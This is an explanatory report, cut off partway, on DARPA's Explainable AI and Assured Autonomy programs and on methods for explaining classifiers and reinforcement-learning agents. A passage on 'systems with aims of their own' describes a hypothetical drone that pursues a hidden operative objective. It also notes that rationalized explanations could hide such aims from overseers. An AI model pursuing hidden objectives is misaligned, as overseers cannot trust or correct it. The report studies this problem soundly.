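# What DARPA's Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programs delivered

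## What the two programs were asked to do

Explainable AI (XAI) and Assured Autonomy were research programs of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the US Department of Defense. Both dealt with machines whose behavior comes from training rather than from rules written by engineers. Under XAI, which began in 2017, researchers built systems meant to explain their decisions to the people relying on them. Under Assured Autonomy, which DARPA announced the same year, researchers looked for ways to show that a vehicle with learned parts will stay safe, and to keep showing it while the vehicle operates.

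DARPA relies on outside teams to do its research. It hires program managers for limited terms and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020), gives them unusual trust and freedom to take risks inside a flat organization. A manager picks a problem and publishes a call for proposals. Universities and companies bid, and the winners work under contract in phases toward a fixed end date. David Gunning wrote the plan for XAI, and Sandeep Neema wrote the one for Assured Autonomy. Each plan covered about four years of work and had to state at the start what the money was for.

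### Networks, policies and objectives

Most of the machines discussed here contain a neural network, a long formula arranged in layers, with many adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

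Engineers train a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, by running labeled examples through it and computing a loss, a number that grows with the errors. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The network's rule for classifying inputs comes from this process, not from a programmer. Anyone can print the weights, but a person can learn very little from a million numbers about why the network labeled a truck as a truck.

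In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and learns from numerical rewards for the results instead of from labeled answers. The agent chooses actions using a learned rule called a policy, π, which gives each action a in each state s a probability π(a|s). Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward.

The program's web page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines a learning-enabled component as one whose behavior depends on knowledge that it acquires and updates through a learning process. Examples include a classifier that recognizes ships, a policy that steers, and a learned model of how the vehicle responds to the rudder. DARPA deliberately used one broad term for all of these, hoping that tools for one kind of component would also work for the others.

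The difference between a system's specified objective and its operative objective also matters for judging both programs. The specified objective is what the designers asked for, whether they express it as a reward, a loss or a written requirement. The operative objective is what the system's behavior is in fact organized to bring about. Suppose engineers train a delivery drone in simulation and reward it for touching down on landing pads, but the pad happens to be the brightest thing on the ground in every training scene. A policy whose operative objective is to reach the brightest patch would earn full reward, even though the specified objective is to land on pads. Tests in the same simulator would not reveal the difference, but over a town where the brightest thing is a wet tin roof in the sun, the drone would land on the roof.

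### Explainable AI

DARPA published the call for XAI on August 10, 2016. The problem it described was partly a result of AI's success. Early AI programs reasoned over symbols that a person could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps that could be used to build an explanation. But they were expensive and brittle, and the learned models that replaced them worked much better but produced no such trace. The stated goal in DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) was a set of techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the new systems without giving up much of their accuracy.

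Gunning (2016), briefing bidders the next day in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, expressed the goal as six questions a user might ask about a machine: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. DARPA was more confident about some of these than others. It hoped first for explanations of single decisions, then for an understanding of a system's overall strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave in future. DARPA acknowledged in the call that most current techniques could not correct mistakes.

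The word "user" had a fairly narrow meaning here. One user was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm that sifts large amounts of data. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the analyst must decide which to pursue. The other user was an operator of an autonomous system. In the call this person is a "test operator", who tries out a newly developed machine and has to work out when to use it on later missions. The operator's job was to decide what to delegate, and in Gunning's slides the system explains itself in an after-action review for that purpose. Neither user was an engineer examining the network to find out what it had learned in training. By 2019 the program's description had dropped the test setting, and the example was an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route.

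The call described two kinds of problem, one for each user. For the analyst, teams would train classifiers on mixed data such as video, images and text. For the operator, they would use reinforcement learning to train policies for a simulated vehicle, and explain the vehicle's higher-level choices rather than its motor control.

Work on Explainable AI began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha list eleven developer teams in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy, and three on both. DARPA required each team to produce a model that was easier to explain and an interface to deliver the explanation, because it expected the advances to come from combining machine learning with research on how people use computers.

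A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, was to summarize what psychologists know about explanation, advise the teams building systems, and turn the theories into a computer model that would predict how well a given explanation works. The Naval Research Laboratory served as the independent evaluator. In the 18-month first phase, developers were to demonstrate their systems on problems of their own choosing. In the 30-month second phase, the systems were to be compared on common problems defined by the evaluator, with measures that included the user's mental model and task performance.

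### Assured Autonomy

DARPA announced the second program, Assured Autonomy, on August 16, 2017. HigherGov's *Assured Autonomy* (2017), a listing of government contract notices, dates the call for proposals to August 18. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) calls the program "an outgrowth from the Explainable Artificial Intelligence program". Both programs start from the worry that nobody can predict what a learned component will do. XAI was supposed to address this by leaving a person better informed, and Assured Autonomy by producing evidence about the machine that holds whether or not anyone understands why it acts as it does.

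Testing alone is an impractical way to show that an autonomous vehicle is safe, because the accidents that matter most are rare. If fatal crashes occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, a fleet has to drive about 3/λ miles without a fatal crash. For a rate of one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States, that is 300 million miles. Showing that the vehicle is somewhat safer than a human driver, rather than just no worse, takes many times more miles. *Assured Autonomy*, the slides from Neema's 2017 briefing to bidders, cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

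Those miles are also evidence only about the software that drove them. DARPA (2017) pointed out in announcing the program that existing safety standards assume a system stops learning once it is in service. If a vehicle keeps learning, its software is no longer the software that was tested. Simulation is cheaper, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about improbable, disastrous events, which are the ones at issue. A simulator can produce only the situations that its builders thought to include or that a search through it finds.

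Neema's slides illustrate the gap with a car's brakes. Engineers can assure an electronic brake that a driver operates with a pedal, because they know the parts and can write down what each should do. The old methods no longer suffice for the same brake when the driver is replaced by a camera, a trained network that recognizes obstacles and a controller that adapts as it operates.

DARPA's approach was continual assurance, in which engineers would assure the system provisionally at design time, then monitor and update that assurance during operation as the vehicle and its surroundings changed. Neema divided the work into four technical areas.

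- **Design for assurance** covered tools to prove properties of systems with learned parts, and simulations that search for behavior nobody expected.
- **Assurance monitoring and control** covered software that runs on the vehicle, enforces limits and notices when conditions drift away from those in the training data. It also covered what Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft* (2017) described as building safety constraints into the learning process.
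- **Dynamic assurance** concerned the assurance case, the structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use. Engineers normally finish this document before a system enters service. Here a computer would re-evaluate it during operation.
- **Integration and experimentation** supplied the vehicles and the test problems.

What Neema called conditional evidence connects the first three areas. A proof about a learned component depends on assumptions, such as that the camera images resemble those in training. The monitors check whether these assumptions hold during operation, and the results strengthen or weaken the assurance case. Neema's example was an unmanned ship. In the first phase, it would learn to recognize other vessels, and engineers would argue that it obeys the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. In the second, it would learn tactics for pursuing an evasive vessel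 under the same rules. In the third, it would learn the dynamics of both ships, and a physical stand-in would replace the simulator.

Neema planned phases of 18, 15 and 15 months, from May 2018 to April 2022, and asked for the scale and complexity of the problems to grow about tenfold from one phase to the next. HigherGov records 34 bids and an April 2018 contract for Vanderbilt University, whose potential value grew from $7.2 million to $9.9 million and whose possible end date moved from April 2022 to August 2024. It also lists a May 2018 contract worth up to $12.6 million for HRL Laboratories, a California research company.

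### What they cost

DARPA's budget justifications list funding for both programs by year. The figures here end with the fiscal 2020 request, so they do not add up to a lifetime cost. The 2017 figure comes from the 2018 document, and the rest come from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019).

| Fiscal year | Explainable AI ($ millions) | Assured Autonomy ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
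| 2017 | 11.09 | none |
| 2018 | 17.45 | 15.70 |
| 2019 | 18.83 | 17.52 |
| 2020 (request) | 26.05 | 25.55 |

The two requests for 2020 come to $51.6 million, about 1.5 percent of DARPA's $3.46 billion in funding that year. The sums for XAI are about what Gunning had told bidders to expect. He planned for eight to twelve developer teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. Eleven teams at those rates would cost between $9 million and $22 million a year.

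### Systems with aims of their own

Neither program set out to find systems that were pursuing a different objective from the one specified. DARPA never raises the possibility in the technical part of the XAI call. Some of the six questions are relevant, though, because an operator who knew why the drone in the example above chose its landing spots, or when it would fail, would have caught the problem. But DARPA asked for explanations that help a user do a job, and it left researchers free to produce them in many ways. One approach it invited was to treat the model as a black box and use "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible accounts of its reasoning. Such an account can be useful to an operator and still be wrong about the computation that produced the decision, so it would not be enough for someone looking for a hidden objective.

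Assured Autonomy covered only goals that someone had already stated. Its launch announcement gave the aim as evidence that a system satisfies "explicitly stated functional and safety goals". An engineer could prove, for example, that a drone never flies below a certain height except to land, but that proof would not rule out landing on roofs. In his slides, Neema promised to "guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments", though DARPA's budget documents use the weaker word "uncertain". The closest the slides come to a system with aims of its own is a call for simulations that "elicit unanticipated behaviors", and the adversary there is outside the vehicle.

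## Methods for explaining what a classifier sees

The teams on the data-analysis half of XAI mostly explained image classifiers. The four methods below differ most in how directly they draw on the network's computation. This matters for faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. RISE works from the classifier's inputs and outputs, while network dissection examines the units inside it. The Berkeley team's written justifications come from a second network trained on sentences that people wrote. Bayesian teaching picks examples to convey a conclusion someone has already reached about the model.

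### Saliency by random masking

A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an input that most affect a model's output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), partly funded by XAI, proposed a simple way to make one. The method covers random parts of an image, runs the classifier on what is left, and repeats this thousands of times. It then gives every pixel an importance score, which is higher if the classifier's score for a chosen class, such as "truck", tends to be high when that pixel is visible. The method does not need access to the classifier's weights.

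Let f(I) be the classifier's score for the class on image I, and let M be a random mask with a 1 for each pixel it keeps and a 0 for each pixel it blacks out. The importance of pixel λ is the average score over the masks that keep it:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws N of them and estimates

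S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where E[M] is the chance that a mask keeps a given pixel.

Take an image cut into four cells. Cell A holds the cab of a truck, B holds its wheels, and C and D hold bare road. Suppose the truck score is a simple sum: 0.65 if A is visible, 0.25 for B, and 0.05 each for C and D. The user doesn't know this and has to recover it from the scores. Each mask keeps a cell with probability one half, and the first four masks happen to be these:

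| Cells kept | Truck score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| C and D | 0.10 |
| A and C | 0.70 |
| B and D | 0.30 |

Here N · E[M] is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the importance of A is (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.60 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.20 for D. The map correctly ranks the cab first and the wheels second. But it gives C twice the importance of D, though both are patches of road, only because C happened to share a mask with the cab. Two more masks, one keeping A and D and the other B and C, would bring both patches to 0.37. Their scores would still not be zero, because a pixel's score includes whatever its visible neighbors contributed, so the scores are mainly useful for comparisons within a map.

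On real images of 224 by 224 pixels, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. They drew each mask on a coarse 7 by 7 grid, enlarged it smoothly and shifted it at random, because blacking out single pixels can sharply change a classifier's score for no good reason. The smoothing leaves some pixels partly dimmed. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the estimate is exactly the mean score with a pixel included only if one ignores the smoothing.

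In one photograph of sheep, a standard classifier also reported a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that the classifier made this mistake because its training photographs contained few black sheep.

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced two automatic tests to tell good maps from bad ones, because an accurate map could score badly on an earlier check. Researchers had often checked whether the map fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object, but a classifier may recognize a car partly by the road under it.

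The deletion test blacks out pixels from most to least important and plots the classifier's score against the fraction removed. If the map is right, the score drops early and the area under the curve is small. In the truck example, deleting A, B, C and D in that order lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, for an area of 0.25. The reverse order gives an area of 0.75. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area indicates a good map. It uses a blurred copy because restoring pixels onto a plain background can create a sharp oval patch that a classifier can label a balloon.

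For the ResNet50 network, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. Grad-CAM, a popular method that needs access to the network's internal signals, scored 0.123 and 0.677. RISE did modestly better on both tests, but the tests suit it because they, like RISE, measure what happens when pixels are removed.

RISE is slow, and its maps can be noisy when an image contains objects of very different sizes. The classifier also never trained on half-blackened photographs, so its score on one may be a reaction to the blackening. Newer methods now outperform RISE. *PhaseWin* (2026) describes a search over image regions that more than doubles RISE's insertion score in one hard setting, where the user is looking for evidence for the correct class after the classifier has chosen a wrong one. Any saliency map gives only a location. If it highlights the wheels, the classifier may be responding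 to their roundness, their blackness or the shadow between them.

### Network dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to identify what a network responds to, rather than where in an image it responds. Most image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same small filter at every position in the image. A unit's output is therefore a coarse map with high values wherever its pattern occurs. Network dissection compares that map with images in which people have outlined known things.

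The user supplies the network, with access to its units, and a labeled collection of images. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into one with 1,197 concepts, covering objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colors. For each unit k they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across the whole collection. The positions above the threshold form a mask, Mₖ. They then measured the overlap between this mask and the region L_c that carries the label c:

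IoU = |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / |Mₖ ∪ L_c|

This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04. This threshold is less lax than it seems because the masks are small by design. If a concept covers 5 percent of the pixels and the mask covers 0.5 percent, the ratio can't exceed 0.1, even if every pixel in the mask belongs to the concept.

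The output is a list of labeled units. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) dissected a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, this time with a 1 percent threshold and 1,825 concepts. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. One unit responded to airplanes, although none of the training labels named airplanes. The network had apparently learned to detect them because they help identify runways and hangars.

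Such a label records only a correlation, so Bau and colleagues also switched units off by forcing their output to zero. The four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. With those four units off, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. With the top 20 off, it fell to 53.5 percent, while accuracy across all 365 scenes barely changed. When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7 percent. This is much better evidence about the computation than a map or a label alone, because it comes from changing the network and observing the result.

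They used the same units to study an adversarial attack, a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network misclassify it. When an attack made the network classify an image of a ski resort as a bedroom, the units for snow and mountains became less active, and units for beds and sofas became active even though the image contained neither.

The first 2017 paper credits funders other than XAI. Its longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), credits XAI, as does the 2020 study.

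Dissection can find only concepts in its collection. A unit that responds to something nobody labeled gets a poor score or a misleading name. In the last convolutional layer of one network, human raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels for the interpretable units, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. They accepted only 37 percent of the automatic labels in the first layer.

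The method also assumes that a concept resides in a single unit. To test this, Bau and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the outputs of 256 units. A rotation loses no information, and the next layer can undo it, so the network's answers need not change. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. This supports the method, because it shows that the original units matched concepts better than random mixtures of them did. It also shows that a network can use a concept that dissection fails to detect.

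### Written justifications

The Berkeley team wanted explanations in sentences. In *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), Dong Huk Park and colleagues describe their system, which takes an image, a question about it and a first network's answer, and produces a sentence justifying the answer and a map pointing to the evidence. According to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025), the system computes the map from the image, question and answer before writing the text.

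To train it, the team paid people online to write justifications for two sets of images, one with questions and answers and one showing human activities. A text generator of this type learns by predicting the next word of a reference sentence. Its loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, image, question, answer)

where wₜ is the t-th word that the person wrote. The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the words a person would have used. It contains no term for how the first network reached its answer.

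Suppose the first network labels a photograph "skiing" because the lower half is white. People who justify that label write about skis and poles, so the second network learns to mention them whenever it receives the label "skiing" and an image that contains them. The second network's explanation is true of the photograph, but it doesn't describe why the first network chose the label. The first network would have given the same label to a photograph of a man standing in a snowy car park.

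The team's early draft, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), reports that the model may attend to different evidence when it makes a decision and when it justifies it. A 2017 abstract with the same title lists a comparison of the two as one of the team's tests. Gunning and Aha classify the method as "post hoc" and list it separately from the team's "introspective" explanations. Petsiuk and colleagues, whose university belonged to the Berkeley-led team, called methods that learn from human-written reasoning "third-person" and wrote that they do not produce high-fidelity explanations.

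The sentences still helped people judge whether the model's answer was right. If a sentence mentions poles and the picture has none, the user has good reason to doubt the answer. But the sentences don't show whether the classifier relies on snow, for example, and each new subject requires more human-written justifications.

### Bayesian teaching

The team at Rutgers University treated explanation as teaching. Their method picks a few examples, often images from the classifier's own training data, that should lead a person to the right belief about the classifier. Yang and Shafto proposed it for explainable AI in a 2017 workshop paper. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the rule for choosing an explanation:

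P_T(x | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | x)

Θ is the target inference, the fact about the model that the user should come to believe. x is a candidate explanation, which might be one image or a set of them. P_L is the learner model, a mathematical stand-in for the person, which gives the probability of believing Θ after seeing x. The teacher selects x with probability P_T, which is proportional to that probability.

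Suppose a classifier tells trucks from cars by shape, but most of the trucks in the training set are green and a user suspects that it uses color. The learner model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each explanation. A green truck labeled "truck" fits both, so the probability of shape stays at 0.5. If the learner model assigns the label "truck" to a white truck with probability 0.9 under the shape explanation and 0.1 under the color explanation, seeing that label raises the probability of shape to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9 by Bayes' rule. The teacher chooses between the two examples in proportion to these resulting probabilities, so it shows the white truck with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 percent.

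Bayesian teaching communicates a finding about a model that other methods have to supply, because its calculation starts from a target, Θ. Either someone already knows, for example, that the classifier relies on shape, or the target has to be something easier to observe, such as the label the classifier gives a particular image. With the easier target, a person can learn to predict the label and still be wrong about the reason for it.

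Choosing good examples also depends on an accurate model of the learner. If real people draw different conclusions from the white truck than the model predicts, the example won't teach them what was intended. In this account, the learner is also passive and can't ask for another example. The training set may not contain a suitable example either. If every truck in it is green and every car is some other color, no selection from it will separate shape from color.

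### The sanity checks

Of the four methods, saliency maps have received by far the most scrutiny. By 2018 researchers had many ways to make them and often judged the results by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) destroyed what the network had learned and checked whether the maps changed.

The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and recomputes the map at each stage. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method that gives similar maps in either test can't be explaining what the trained network learned.

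The plain gradient, which measures how much the score responds to a slight change in each pixel, passed, as did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its map of a bird looked the same whether the network's weights were trained or random. Adebayo and colleagues noted that an edge detector, a simple, untrained filter that marks outlines, produces very similar pictures. A person sees the bird's outline in the map and concludes that the network relied on the bird.

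The results for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, were harder to interpret. The bird stayed visible in its maps after several layers had been randomized, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were scrambled almost at once. The comparison did not include RISE, which would be unlikely to fail in the same way because it builds its map entirely from the network's output scores.

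In one of several replies, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argue that the result depends on the task. They built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, any map that picks out the object will look much the same for every network.

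The most thorough reply came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Adebayo and colleagues had measured the similarity of two maps partly with an index that depends on their covariance, the tendency to be bright in the same places. Random noise has no covariance with anything, so a method that ignored the network and output noise would get an excellent score.

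Binder and colleagues also showed that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behavior intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank before and after randomization, and the two maps will look alike. In tests that cover up parts of the image, Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backward through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer. Several members of the group had invented LRP and had a stake in the outcome, but the argument about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on that.

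These replies are a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But they don't explain why a map would stay the same after every layer has been randomized, because no trained early layers remain to account for the similarity. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified responded to randomization, which suggests that discarding negative values is the problem.

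Passing a check for sensitivity to the model's weights is still fairly weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, treats this sensitivity as necessary but not sufficient. Such checks remain in use as a minimum test, and the reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) asks researchers to report the result of at least one.

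### Recent tests of faithfulness

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a map reveals that a classifier has learned to rely on a spurious clue, which is closer to what a user would want to know. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog images and 20 percent of the cat images, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help tell them apart. In the third, the training images had no watermark.

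The networks from the first setting did learn to rely on the watermark. They scored a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat 92 percent of the time on images with the same pattern of watermarks, but only 79 percent of the time when the watermark was no longer a clue. Clark and colleagues made maps with five popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, and measured how much importance fell on the watermark.

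All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three settings, even for networks trained on images without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance assigned to it, while its role in training explained at most 3 percent. The maps again resembled the output of an edge detector. A user who inferred from a highlighted watermark that the network relied on it would be right in one of the three settings.

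The experiment used small networks and did not include RISE or Grad-CAM. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether importance scores were positive or negative, a choice critics had already objected to in the 2018 checks. But a user checking whether a classifier relies on a shortcut would normally look at a map that ignores signs in the same way, so the result is hard to dismiss.

One possible improvement is to analyze saliency maps together instead of one at a time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) introduces tables that add up saliency by type of image region, such as sky or wheel, across many images. In its experiments, these tables exposed shortcuts that were present in only a small fraction of images and barely affected accuracy. However, the totals will reflect any faults in the individual maps, such as a bias toward sharp edges.

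The deletion and insertion tests also have problems. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied several saliency methods to a classifier of breast scans and varied how they removed parts of the image. When they painted the parts black, the HiResCAM method gave an area of 0.358 and deleting in random order gave 0.355 (lower is better), so HiResCAM seemed no better than chance. When they instead made the network skip those parts in its computation, HiResCAM gave 0.417 and random order 0.512, so HiResCAM was clearly better than chance. The maps and the network were the same in both cases. The classifier was right on only 57 percent of the test scans, so the exact ranking of methods may not carry over to more accurate classifiers, but painting parts black is close to what the original deletion test does.

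Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to produce maps that directly maximize the insertion score. The network works well and runs much faster than methods like RISE. Because it was trained to maximize the insertion score, a high score is not independent evidence that its maps are right, so it matters that the maps also did well on other measures and passed a weight-randomization test. Møller and colleagues call the verification of such maps an open question.

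Faithfulness is difficult to evaluate partly because it has more than one reasonable definition. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are sufficiency, which measures how much of the score remains when the classifier gets only the highlighted parts, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much the score drops when those parts are removed.

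Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to its truck score if it finds a cab, a cargo bed, or both, and 0.4 if it finds wheels. For an image with all three, one explanation highlights the cab and another highlights the wheels. The cab explanation does better on sufficiency because the cab alone yields 0.6, while the wheels alone yield 0.4. The wheels explanation does better on comprehensiveness because removing the wheels lowers the truck score by 0.4, while removing the cab doesn't change it, since the cargo bed is still there.

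Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of an explanation has to determine the choice of measure. Their test case is the notice US lenders must send rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the rejection. They examined one bank's proposed procedure for picking those reasons and found that the law and the form of the notice determine some of the choices in the procedure but leave others open.

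## Methods for explaining why an agent acts

A classifier gives one answer to one input, so an explanation can point to part of an image. An agent's actions matter because of their consequences, which sometimes come hundreds of steps later, and a map of what the agent was responding to doesn't show what it stood to gain. The XAI teams working on autonomy therefore tried other kinds of explanation. Researchers at Oregon State University broke an agent's expected reward into named parts and, in separate work, reduced trained policies to small diagrams. Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, changed features of a situation to see which altered an agent's action. The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) tried to teach users what simulated drones were good and bad at.

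### Splitting the reward

Many agents estimate a Q-value for each possible action and take the action with the highest value. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. If a racing agent swerves because swerving has a Q-value of 7 and driving straight has 4, an observer can't tell from those values whether it swerved to avoid an obstacle or to take a shorter line to the finish.

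The reward is often a sum of terms that the designers wrote down separately, such as a payment for each delivery and a charge for fuel. In 2019 Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping these terms apart during training. For each reward type c, the agent learns a value Q_c(s, a), the amount of that type it expects to collect. It still picks the action with the highest total:

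Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, the method subtracts their values type by type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Suppose a delivery drone reaches a windy mountain pass, where it can advance or wait.

| Reward type | Advance | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +10 | +4 | +6 |
| Damage | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Fuel | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | +3 |

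Juozapaitis and colleagues call the differences for the three types a reward difference explanation. Some agents have ten or more reward types, too many for a user to take in at a glance, so the researchers also defined a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. Its main part is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Advancing has disadvantages of 2 + 1 = 3, and the advantage of 6 on delivery exceeds that, so delivery alone is sufficient.

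The full definition adds a second part, the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of those advantages necessary. To find it, the method adds up the chosen advantages except the smallest, then looks for disadvantages that exceed the sum. Here the only chosen advantage is delivery, so the sum is zero and either disadvantage exceeds it. The method selects the larger one, damage. The user learns that the drone advanced to make the delivery despite the expected damage.

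These explanations are accurate only if the separate values are, and an obvious way to learn those values gets them wrong. An earlier method trained each Q_c as if the agent would pursue only type c from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world that contained gold bars and a treasure that ended the game. The agent walked to the cell just below the treasure and then pushed against a wall until time ran out. Its value for gold was calculated as if it would go for the gold next, and its value for treasure as if it would go for the treasure, so every move except taking the treasure appeared to lead to both.

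Their remedy was to update every Q_c using the same next action, the one that is best for the total. After the agent receives reward r_c and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves Q_c(s, a) toward

r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺), where a⁺ is the action that maximizes Σ_c Q_c(s′, a)

and γ is the discount on later rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each Q_c converges to its correct value if the agent stores its values in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in the grid world the values that their networks learned came very close to the exact ones.

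The researchers also used the method on Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. They split the reward into eight types, including a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing safely and a penalty for using fuel. Four were shaping rewards, which are small rewards for progress that designers add to make learning easier. The researchers compared firing the main engine with doing nothing when the lander was near the landing pad. The explanation consisted of shaping rewards for speed and for distance to the pad. They were surprised that the crash penalty mattered so little.

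That result is easy to overinterpret because the method reports differences between two actions, so anything the agent expects equally after both cancels out. An agent that lands reliably will probably land whether or not it fires the engine at this moment. If so, the crash penalty cancels out too, even if it strongly shaped the policy.

The separate values also exposed a fault in training that a single combined value would have hidden. Some agents predicted large positive totals for reward types that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the algorithm that adjusts the weights, which had produced small positive errors early on that later updates amplified.

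Reward decomposition explains the agent's choice much more faithfully than the Berkeley team's written justifications do, because the user sees the same numbers that the agent compares. But a neural network produces each number, and the method doesn't explain why the network predicts +10 from advancing. The designer names the reward types, so a bar labeled "delivery" shows what the reward was given for, which may differ from what the network has learned to recognize.

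The designer has to supply a reward that divides into meaningful terms, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this division has to be made before the agent starts learning. According to Gunning and Aha, the Oregon State team planned to have programmers write an agent as an ordinary program, leave some decisions open for reinforcement learning to fill in, and label the reward types as they wrote. The method as designed doesn't help with an agent that has already been trained on a single combined reward.

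Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the idea only in the grid world and Lunar Lander. They mention the video game Dota 2 as a natural use, since one agent's reward there had more than ten types. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Oregon State researchers also tried such explanations on people without AI training. Others have since taken up the method. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to actor-critic algorithms, a large family that trains a policy and a value estimate together, and uses it to find out why training fails. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several systems that combine it with other kinds of explanation.

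### Reducing a policy to a diagram

Some policies are recurrent networks, which store a memory as a list of numbers, h. At every step, the network updates h using the current observation and the previous value of h, then chooses an action based on h. This lets the agent act on something it saw earlier, but it also makes the agent harder to understand, because the numbers in h have no assigned meaning.

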